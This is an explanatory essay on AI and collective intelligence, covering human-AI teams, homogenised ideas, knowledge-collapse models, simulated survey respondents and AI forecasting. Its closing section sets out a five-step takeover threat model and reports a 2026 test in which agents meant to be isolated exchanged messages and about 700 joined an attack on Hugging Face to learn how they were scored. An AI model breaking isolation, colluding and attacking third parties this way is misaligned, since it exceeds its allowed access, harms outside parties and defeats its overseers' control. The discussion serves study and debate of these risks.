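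In 2025, Farrell, Shalizi and their colleagues thought that systems which explore the world, revise their beliefs and set themselves new goals were still far off. The mathematical proofs and security flaws that AI systems found in 2026 are awkward for this view, since nobody had written them down for a model to retrieve. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) still calls it a category error to see large models as agents in the making. But something can be both a social technology and an agent. A court is clearly a social technology, and List and Pettit gave good reasons to treat it as an agent too. The comparison of large models with print and markets seems right about where the models got most of their abilities, but it is a worse guide to what an AI agent might discover with a laboratory or a proof checker.

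Print and markets changed how well people worked, how similar their ideas became and who had a reason to produce knowledge, which suggests looking for the same kinds of effects from AI.

### Does a person with AI beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, usually with a person making the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone. Two tasks with the same experimental design show how this can happen:

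| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people and the AI made errors independently, at least one of them would be right about 88 percent of the reviews and 95 percent of the birds. To benefit, a person has to know whether to believe their own answer or the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, whereas people who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one overrule the AI at the wrong times. Across all the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

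Stronger models haven't removed the problem. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all with generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. But people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

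That second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. It may also be slightly too pessimistic, because picking the better of two noisy scores after seeing them tends to favor a lucky one. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated review. Still, the result matches the earlier one, even though the two reviews share almost no studies. As models improve, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel reviews, where giving a person the final say lowers accuracy. Combinations did better in experiments that gave people and AI different parts of the job, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

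Nearly all of this concerns one person with one AI system. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) also tested teams, in a workshop where 776 Procter & Gamble employees worked on real product problems. Individuals with AI did about as well as two-person teams without it. Without AI, engineers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with AI both groups proposed a mixture. A company that made its teams smaller because of these results would lose any of the second person's knowledge that the AI couldn't supply.

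### Better ideas that resemble each other

In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote unaided, while others could ask a language model for one starting idea or for up to five. Readers rated the five-idea group's stories about 8 percent more novel than the unaided ones, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI help were more similar to each other. Each writer had a reason to use the model, even though readers would get less variety if they all did.

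Doshi and Hauser's writers all used the same model, but different models also tend to give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two models from one company produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

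A high similarity score doesn't by itself show a lack of ideas, since any two descriptions of a phone case have much in common. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those of answers to unrelated requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the scores of answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold for sameness. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. In the paper's own test of 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the answers about time mentioned a river, but less common metaphors also appeared. Changing the instructions was enough to increase variety.

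Neither study collected metaphors about time from people. Many people might have said "river" too, so the studies can't show whether AI is less varied than the people it learned from.

When people's judgements are averaged, one can calculate how much accuracy is lost as their errors become more similar. Suppose that 100 people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, and that a shared AI adviser raises it to 0.3. Their average, which was about as accurate as that of nine independent judges, is now about as accurate as that of three. The adviser would have to reduce the variance of each person's errors by 64 percent to keep the average as accurate as before.

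Outside the laboratory, the most extensive evidence is about science. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. To measure breadth, they placed papers on a map with similar topics close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less ground than batches of other papers. Scientists who followed up AI papers also engaged with each other 22 percent less than those who followed up other papers. AI seems to draw scientists towards topics that already have plenty of data.

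This is weaker evidence that science is narrowing than it sounds. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, and papers that share any method might cover less ground than a mixed set. Productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI, although AI users' advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. Most of the papers used older methods, such as programs that classify images or measurements, so the results for language models are preliminary.

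The game of Go is a counterexample. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman Go programs appeared, the players made better moves and more new ones. AlphaGo and its successors had found strategies that people had missed, and players could study why they worked. A language model that mostly returns the most common idea in its training text won't have the same effect.

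### Asking in private

When a programmer asks a question on the website Stack Overflow, anyone with the same problem can later find the answer, whereas a chatbot's answer is normally seen only by the person who asked. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 percent in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. They compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful. The average quality of posts didn't change noticeably, so Stack Overflow wasn't just losing its worst questions.

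Other sites held up better. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen (2024) also found a fall at Stack Overflow, but none in programmers' communities on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites evidence that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But Neal Reeves, Wenjie Yin and Elena Simperl (2024) found no drop in readers, edits or editors across whole language editions, though readership grew more slowly in languages whose speakers had access to ChatGPT.

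*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) adds that the missing questions may have moved to company wikis and private chats. The knowledge would then still exist, but strangers couldn't find it.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu and colleagues show how such a loss could reinforce itself. In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a case learns about both, and her whole community can use what she learns about the disease. But she studies only to get her own decision right, because her contribution to shared knowledge is too small to benefit her noticeably. If AI provides the specific knowledge, she has less reason to study.

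Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge, and Y the precision of a person's specific knowledge, including what the AI provides. Errors follow a bell curve with variance 1/X or 1/Y, and anything within 1 of the truth counts as right. In a simple version of the model, each person's effort is

effort = [G(X) × g(Y)]^ε

G(X) is the chance of getting the general part right. The second term, g(Y), is the extra chance of getting the specific part right from a little more precision, and it shrinks as the AI improves. The exponent ε is the *elasticity of effort*, which measures how strongly effort responds to its reward. If ε is 5, halving the reward cuts effort to 1/32 of what it was. The next generation inherits a stock X′ given by

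1/X′ = 1/(X + k × effort) + d

Here k measures how much people learn and how well they pool their knowledge, and d measures how fast that knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

The table shows where a community with plenty of knowledge ends up for one set of invented numbers (ε = 5, k = 10,000, d = 0.1, and a precision of 1 for specific knowledge before anyone studies or asks an AI):

| Precision added by AI | Specific part right | General part right | Both right |
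|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 98% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 95% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 76% | 59% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 0% | 0% |

Modestly accurate AI improves people's decisions, because the better advice outweighs the loss of general knowledge. With more accurate AI, people get more of the specifics right but make worse decisions. Once accuracy passes a threshold somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6, the community can no longer sustain any general knowledge. Even at 0.5, general knowledge would collapse in a community that began by getting the general part right less than about a third of the time.

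Such a collapse can sustain itself only if ε is above 4. When X is tiny, G(X) shrinks like √X, so effort shrinks like X^(ε/2), while the effort needed to keep up with a changing world shrinks like X². If ε is above 4, effort falls faster than the effort needed, and the remaining knowledge dwindles. If ε is below 4, a small stock of knowledge grows back, although better AI still leaves the community with less general knowledge than before.

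Nobody has measured ε for learning. With ε at 5, a 10 percent cut in the reward would reduce effort by 41 percent. Economists usually estimate that working hours respond far less to wages, though studying is easier to skip than work. Doctors and lawyers must train regardless of what AI can do, so their effort probably responds less than a hobbyist's.

The model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi object that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has added a great deal to what biologists know, and that AI could help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that produces its own data, and find that as long as this data can't fully replace human effort, the trap remains but some general knowledge survives in it. This answers part of the objection, but it is less reassuring if AI systems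 can do the research themselves, since human effort might then matter much less.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for assuming that people are all alike and that generations never overlap. She argues that including grandmothers would change the model's results about stability. In real communities, older people can keep teaching what the young have no immediate reason to learn, which would at least slow the decline.

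Some of the proposed remedies are much more practical than others. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the research centre at MIT that published the model, describes a temporary ban on agentic AI to let knowledge recover, followed by a permanent limit on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no developer has a reason to make its product worse and that governments would struggle to enforce a limit. In the model, better sharing of what people learn always helps, and it needs no such limit. But the AI accuracy a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its size, so each further increase in accuracy requires multiplying the number of people who share knowledge.

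AI could do some of this pooling. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models an AI system that trains on what people believe and that people then learn from. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across different settings. Separate systems trained on local or specialised data do improve it, and replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject. The advantage of separate systems resembles that of partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment. Like knowledge collapse, though, it is a mathematical result that nobody has yet observed in a society.

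### Help with agreeing and with finding out

AI can also help a group combine its members' opinions. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system chooses one statement by applying a voting rule to the predicted rankings, then revises it after the members criticise it.

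More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The revised statements also gave weight to the minority's criticisms. In a further trial, the researchers repeated the procedure with about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, but no law or budget depended on the outcome. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement.

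Correcting false statements also requires agreement. On the social network X, users write notes to correct misleading posts, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Soham De and colleagues (2024) report that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never get one that passes. They had a language model combine the proposed notes into new ones, and used past ratings to predict which would appeal to both sides. In an experiment with 100 posts, people preferred the AI's note to the best existing one 75 percent of the time. In 2025, X began to let AI systems write notes, which people still rate. If AI also rated the notes, agreement between raters would mean much less, because copies of a model agree so easily.

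The evidence on searching for facts is mixed. Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) had people compare cars using an ordinary search engine or a language model. Those who used the model finished faster and were about as accurate on routine questions. But when the model gave wrong information, many people accepted it and did worse than those who used the search engine. Marking the doubtful parts of the model's answers helped people catch the errors.

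Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. It had learned from past conversations which replies tended to solve customers' problems, and it suggested similar ones. Workers solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled workers improved most, apparently because the assistant passed on what the best workers already did. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. They had supplied many of the good answers the assistant learned from, but had no new reason to look for better ones.

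## Can AI model and predict a whole society?

An AI assistant that suggests replies to customers predicts, in a small way, how people will react. Researchers now also use language models as stand-ins for people in surveys, experiments and simulated towns. If the stand-ins were accurate enough, a government could test a new tax in a simulation of its country before introducing it.

### Simulated people

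In 2023, the computer scientist Joon Sung Park and his colleagues filled a virtual town with 25 AI agents, each with its own character. The software kept a record of everything an agent saw and did, retrieved the relevant entries when the agent had to act, and regularly had the language model draw broader conclusions from the record. Without these steps, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents lose coherence within hours of simulated time. When the researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, word spread through the town, and five of the twelve invited agents came.

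In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park's team tested how believable people found the town's agents. This doesn't show that the agents can predict what real people will do, since a novelist's characters can be believable too. Testing the agents' accuracy requires comparing them with real people.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, covering their life stories and their views on society. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer questions as that person would. In the first version of the study, the simulations matched people's survey answers 85 percent as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The researchers have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5,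 a model from 2026. These are its results on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Everyone gives the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

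So a demographic profile was hardly better than assuming that everyone thinks alike, while the interviews helped a good deal. The transcripts contained direct answers to only about one question in ten, and the model often had to infer the rest, for example that a full-time student probably doesn't have a boss. But in games played for real money, the simulated people were too rational, and even the most detailed simulations predicted real people's choices no better than assuming that everyone made the average choice.

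Unfamiliar questions are a harder test. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built "digital twins", AI copies of particular people, from their answers to over 500 questions, then put the people and their twins through 19 new studies. The twins' answers correlated only 0.20 with the real people's answers, compared with 0.15 for simulations that used only demographic facts. The twins estimated the average answer about as accurately as a sample of ten real people. Adding a thousand more twins would improve the estimate less than adding real people, because the new twins would mostly repeat the same errors.

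Raw accuracy can also mislead. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) describes an attempt to predict the reactions of 1,511 Serbian adults to social media posts. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* reports that the models were right 70.7 percent of the time, but always guessing the most common reaction would have been right 79.3 percent of the time. In a second test, which took such guessing into account, the best models did slightly better than chance.

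### Why the missing variety matters

Simulated people also differ too little from each other. In the newer results of Park and colleagues, simulations based on demographic facts gave answers with 70 percent of the spread of real answers, and adding interviews and surveys raised this to 87 percent. The simulated people's opinions also followed their political ideology too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the real people, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in those given the most information. Real conservatives hold more liberal opinions than simulated ones do, and real liberals hold more conservative opinions than simulated ones do.

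A small error about one person can make a simulation badly wrong about a crowd. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a hundred people in a square. The first will riot whatever happens, the second will join once one person is rioting, the third once two people are, and so on, so all hundred end up rioting. If a simulation describes 99 of them correctly but has the second person wait for two others, it will predict that the first person riots alone. A simulation that leaves out unusual people is also likely to leave out the people who set off events like this.

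Researchers have built simulations with a million agents, in which rumours spread and opinions polarise much as they do online. These simulations are useful for studying how such things could happen. But modelling a particular society also requires agents that resemble its members, and *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* suggests that today's models are still far from providing them. Models also tend to do best on Western, English-speaking and richer countries, according to *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*.

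### Predicting an experiment

A government choosing between two campaigns mainly needs to know how much each would change people's minds. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), had GPT-4 play representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. It answered as people who had received a message and as people who hadn't, and the difference between the answers was the predicted effect. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as good as human forecasts. The result held for studies that GPT-4 couldn't have read about in training.

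The published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, adds a second set of 15 very large studies, where the correlations were lower but still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. It also confirms that the model overestimates effects. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, which dates the publication to July 2026, puts the predicted effects at about twice the real ones. Halving every prediction would not reliably correct this, because the exaggeration varies. In five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, the simulations typically exaggerated effects about fivefold, even with interview and survey data. They still ranked the five effects well, so for now the method is better at picking promising ideas than at estimating how much they will achieve.

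A simulation can produce realistic survey answers and still be wrong about how much an intervention changes them. Suppose support for a policy is 60 percent without a campaign and 62 percent with it, and a simulation gives 59 and 64. Each figure is within two points of the truth, but the predicted effect is 5 points instead of 2. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in experiments about climate change. Three language models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple formulas fitted to real answers, but their errors in predicting the effects were twice as large. Choosing the instructions that produced the most realistic answers usually made the predicted effects less accurate.

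The errors were larger for what people did than for what they believed. Belief in climate change and action on it correlated at 0.11 among real people but at 0.39 among simulated people. The models seem to overstate how closely people's actions follow their opinions. Li and Ji used small, older models, so newer ones may well do better, but researchers still have to check them against real effects.

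### AI forecasters against people

An AI system can also forecast events without simulating people. To estimate whether a shipping route will reopen by a certain date, it can search the news, work out how often similar disputes have ended in time, and state a probability. In the summer of 2025, a bot run by the forecasting website Metaculus came 37th of 551 in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on current events, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth.

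The winning margin over people may be smaller than this suggests. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares Cup results to exhibition matches, and its author has little reason to play the results down, since he works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies. An AI may also gain from having time to answer every question and update every answer. In February, Metaculus (2026) expected AI to overtake its professional forecasters only by mid-2027, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, until February, a team of professionals had won every comparison with a team of bots. But in July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the regularly updated test ForecastBench, found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. The best AI forecasters now seem roughly as good as the best people on ordinary questions.

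The best systems use several models from different companies. The models research separate parts of a question and then debate the answer. The systems' developers can also give an AI only the information available before a past event, have it forecast the outcome, then wipe its memory, change its instructions and try again, which is impossible with people.

Planning a society requires conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if a particular choice were made. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast may not help with planning. For example, shares might usually fall after a certain party wins because voters turn to it when the economy is already weakening. Keeping that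 party out of office would then not prevent the fall.

### When a forecast changes what happens

Some difficulties would remain for a far more capable forecaster. Suppose that 80 percent of a town would go to the beach on Sunday, but that a published forecast of crowds puts some people off. If the forecast is that a share f will go, the share that actually goes is

outcome = 0.8 − 0.5f

A forecaster who keeps her forecast private can correctly predict that a fraction 0.8 of people will go. If she publishes a forecast f, the fraction who go becomes 0.8 − 0.5f. Only 0.4 go if she publishes 0.8, and 0.6 go if she publishes 0.4. Her published forecast comes true only if f = 0.8 − 0.5f, which gives f ≈ 0.533. Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*.

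In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast exists under quite general conditions. Suppose the forecast is of a share, and let R(f) be the outcome when the forecast is f. Assume that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Since R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, R(f) − f is at least zero when f is 0 and at most zero when f is 1. It must therefore equal zero for some f from 0 to 1, and that f is a correct forecast. Fixed-point theorems extend the result to many linked forecasts, but finding the right combination may take an enormous number of trials.

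Several conflicting forecasts may also each come true if people believe them. Depositors leave their money in a bank if they expect few withdrawals, but rush to take it out if they expect a run. A forecaster whom everybody trusts could therefore make either forecast come true by publishing it, so a perfect record would be weak evidence of how well she understood banking.

If a small change in a published forecast can make the outcome jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a government closes schools whenever the published chance of an epidemic is 50 percent or more. With the schools closed the chance is 10 percent, and with them open it is 90 percent. Any forecast below 50 percent makes the true chance 90 percent, and any other forecast makes it 10 percent. No number is right, so more intelligence doesn't help. The forecaster can still tell the government what it needs to know by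 publishing both conditional forecasts, 90 percent with the schools open and 10 percent with them closed.

### Can AI plan an economy?

In 1920, the economist Ludwig von Mises started the *socialist calculation debate*. He argued that without market prices, planners couldn't tell whether a railway was worth the steel it used. Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could set prices themselves and raise them whenever goods ran short. In 1967 he added that a computer could solve the necessary equations in less than a second.

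AI has revived the argument over central planning. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that big data would expand the role of planning. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI can put local know-how into a form that a central office can use, and so may favour more centralised decisions. The customer-support assistant did something similar with the best workers' habits. Making local know-how available in this way weakens Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the people on the spot.

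Hayek's followers reply that no computer can collect some of the knowledge in advance, because it doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows whether a town will support a second bakery until somebody opens one, and the first baker doesn't know how cheaply she can make bread until a rival forces her to find out. Hayek called competition a "discovery procedure" in 1968, and Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela have used the idea against newer proposals for planning by computer.

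This is a strong argument against a planner who only analyses records, but a planner could open trial bakeries too. Large companies already test products and prices this way. Simulated customers might replace some of the trials, though probably not the most important ones. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) found in *Snake Oil or Panacea?* that language models' predictions of behaviour can fail badly under new conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship. A truly new product would be such a condition. The planner would also need a reason to close the bakeries that failed. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that socialist governments kept rescuing firms that lost money, and better forecasts alone wouldn't have stopped them.

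### Forecasting the other forecasters

In the 1950s, the philosopher Karl Popper made the related argument that the course of history depends partly on future discoveries, and that nobody can predict the content of a discovery without making it first. If AI systems make more of the discoveries, a forecaster has to anticipate their ideas as well. This is a stronger objection to detailed histories of the future than to forecasts. People who expected AI to beat the best forecasters in 2026 or 2027, for example, didn't need to know how it would do so.

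AI forecasters are also becoming part of the society they forecast. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of Mantic says customers already use its forecasts to trade, and a founder of Preseen expects AI to dominate prediction markets soon. A model trained on last year's markets would reflect the behavior of traders who have since left or bought the same software. If the model finds a reliable way to make money, its rivals will probably find it too, and their trades will move the price until the profit disappears.

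A forecaster much more capable than everyone else might be able to simulate the rest. But if two forecasters are equally capable, each would have to predict the other's predictions, which depend in turn on its own. Game theorists avoid this regress by looking for a set of strategies in which each player's choice is best given the others'. Such a set is another fixed point, and again there may be several. A forecaster can often avoid the problem by predicting less. For example, a supermarket can estimate its Christmas bread sales without modelling its competitors' software.

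### A forecasting system for the planet

*Save 2050*, an August 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, makes the most ambitious current proposal. It describes an open network where people and AI agents could register predictions, each with a date, place, probability and assumptions. Later predictions could build on earlier ones, so a forecast of emissions might use one of energy policy. Large simulations would combine the predictions into consistent pictures of the future that people could search like the web. As events unfolded, the system would reward accurate forecasters, pass part of the reward to those whose predictions they had used, and rebuild its pictures from the new facts.

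One of their sample questions is what the weather and rush-hour traffic in Beijing will be like on the evening of 5 July 2050. Meteorologists can't usually forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead, because tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow large enough to change it. For 2050, the system could at best predict what July evenings in Beijing will typically be like.

Another problem with predictions about 2050 is that few people will work carefully for a reward 24 years away. Zhang and colleagues want to score such predictions along the way, partly by comparing them with other people's, much as futures traders settle their gains and losses every day. But a wheat future eventually has to match the price of real wheat, while nothing comparable corrects a prediction about 2050 in the meantime. They acknowledge this problem and the risk that similar AI models will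 make the same mistakes, and they propose rewarding forecasters whose errors differ from the others'. That works once the answers are known, but until then nobody can tell whether a forecaster who disagrees with the rest is thinking independently or making things up.

They want the system to show the future without intervening in it, but they also expect it to influence what people do once they trust it. A gloomy forecast might persuade people to give up. They therefore recommend conditional forecasts and several scenarios side by side, which is sensible. They also rightly warn that no company should own the system, but they claim too much when they call it an organ that would represent humanity's "collective consciousness". Accurate forecasts would be evidence only of performance, and nothing in the design could test for consciousness.

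Zhang and colleagues haven't built the system and present no trial results. Their case rests on progress in the system's separate parts, such as AI forecasting and digital models of the Earth. Their schedule has the planetary stage beginning in 2041 at the earliest. Researchers could run a much smaller test now by collecting a few hundred forecasts about electricity use in one country, feeding them into a linked simulation, and checking whether it predicts better than a weighted average of the same forecasts.

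## Could superhuman AI come to dominate human collectives?

People would still have to decide how to act on a planetary forecasting system's forecasts. Many researchers worry that AI will end up making those decisions too. One objection is that AI would only be the latest superintelligence. Humanity, its markets and its large companies can all do things that no single person can, so people have arguably lived with superintelligences for centuries.

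### Are companies superintelligent?

Nobody could design an airliner alone, down to the alloy in the turbine blades, but a few companies deliver hundreds a year. A company can work in many countries at once and outlive everyone who founded it. It can also keep selling cigarettes even when most of its staff hope their own children won't smoke. In 2017, the novelist Charles Stross described companies as a slow kind of AI, and Genewein and colleagues mention a similar argument by Richard Danzig about bureaucracies and markets.

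But a company relies on human brains, which exchange ideas by talking and writing. In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They discussed the position, took advice from four young experts, and voted on each move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. The crowd played far better than its typical member and gave him a hard game. But it was not clearly better than the best individual player, whereas a chess program on a phone today would beat either side.

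Recruiting more people helps little with such tasks. If ability follows a bell curve, the best person in a city of a million is about 4.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of the world's eight billion people is about 6.4 above.

Like teams of AI agents, companies do best when they can divide the work, and have much less of an advantage when one person has to hold the whole problem in mind. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing AI on a problem of this kind by seeing whether a system with only the information Einstein had could come up with general relativity. Ten thousand ordinary physicists working together might not have done so.

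Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition of superintelligence than their own. A system would qualify if it did virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. No company could meet that standard, because people do its thinking. This dependence on people is one reason governments, unions and customers can restrain companies.

### What a collective of AIs gains and pays

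Slow communication forces large human organisations into layers. If each manager can deal with ten people, a company of about a million has six links between its head and the most junior staff. If each link loses a fifth of the useful information, about a quarter (0.8⁶ = 0.26) reaches the top. If each manager could deal with a thousand people, there would be only two links, and 64 percent would reach the top. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might talk to every employee directly.

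A developer can pass learning directly between copies of a model by letting a thousand of them practise different jobs, averaging the changes to their weights, and giving the result to every copy. This requires the copies to be nearly alike. A record of what another agent did may not be enough to learn how to act, because it doesn't always show what would have happened if that agent had chosen differently.

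AI collectives can grow quickly as well. Keeping computer chips improving at their old pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and people take years to train. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. The developer could also save the complete state of an artificial expert, switch the expert off for a decade and then restart it.

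However, a large AI collective needs a great deal of electricity and must spend resources on coordination, and its copies tend to have the same ideas. Much of the gain from today's AI teams comes from working in parallel rather than from real specialisation, since a team's "lawyer" and "accountant" are often the same model with different instructions. Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, argues that slow speech helped people by forcing them to form compact, abstract ideas. Machines that can send each other everything may have less need to form such ideas. Models seem to pick up human abstractions from text, but Genewein and colleagues don't know whether that is enough.

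### One system outgrows everyone

The best-known route to domination begins with an AI that improves itself. Schneider calls it the "Standard View". It needs roughly five steps:

1. AI becomes about as good at AI research as the best people.
2. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner.
3. One system gets so far ahead that its rivals can't catch up.
4. It pursues something that people would oppose.
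5. It gains control of enough money, machines or weapons before anyone can stop it.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the second step. Suppose an AI's ability, on some scale, takes a year to double the first time, and a rival follows the same path six months behind.

| Time each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | The leader's ability compared with the rival's by then |
|---|---|---|
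| 20% less than the one before | 4.5 years | 7.7 times |
| The same as the one before | 10 years | 1.4 times |
| 20% more than the one before | 26 years | 1.06 times |

A lead of six months becomes decisive in the first case and almost disappears in the last. Nobody knows which case is right, and Genewein and colleagues point out that there is no historical precedent to estimate it from. They also list things that could slow the process. Building better chips and running experiments take time however quickly an AI can think. Developers also need to test whether a system has really improved, which becomes harder once it does things that no person can judge.

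The third step looks weakest. A lasting lead requires conditions like those in the first row to persist for years, while competitors hire the leader's staff, study its products or steal its model. A government could also take over the leading project. The step might still hold if the doublings came within weeks, because rivals would have little time to react.

### Heylighen's case against a single ruler

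Heylighen thinks the argument first goes wrong at the second step. In his view, most important decisions concern people, markets, weather and other things that nobody can predict well, so more reasoning soon yields diminishing returns. An AI that rewrites its own program may run faster, as it would on a better processor, but it would still need to try things out in the world, which is where he thinks new knowledge comes from.

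He also argues that no machine could carry out a plan such as removing every obstacle to its goal. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible versions, and the number of possible plans in the real world is unlimited. The obstacles to making paperclips include termites, floods and software bugs, and removing one obstacle can create another. For example, replacing wood with metal would prevent termite damage but make rust a problem.

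This is a good argument against an all-powerful planner, but a ruler only needs to plan better than its opponents. Genewein and colleagues compare this to chess, where perfect play would need an impossible amount of searching, but programs that use good shortcuts play far better than any person.

Heylighen also argues that language models lack the drives of living things. Evolution removed organisms that failed to look after themselves, whereas a language model's goals come from its users. He thinks a model would also find harmful steps too implausible to consider, because it has absorbed human values along with human knowledge. An incident in July 2026 makes this last claim hard to accept. METR reported the following month that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test of hacking skills, although they were supposed to be isolated from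 each other. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. The agents chose harmful means to reach a fairly ordinary goal, though this is not evidence of a drive to rule.

Heylighen makes one exception. If AI agents could copy themselves with variations, those best at spreading would multiply, whether or not they were useful to people. They might then compete with people for electricity. He therefore advises against giving agents the power to replicate.

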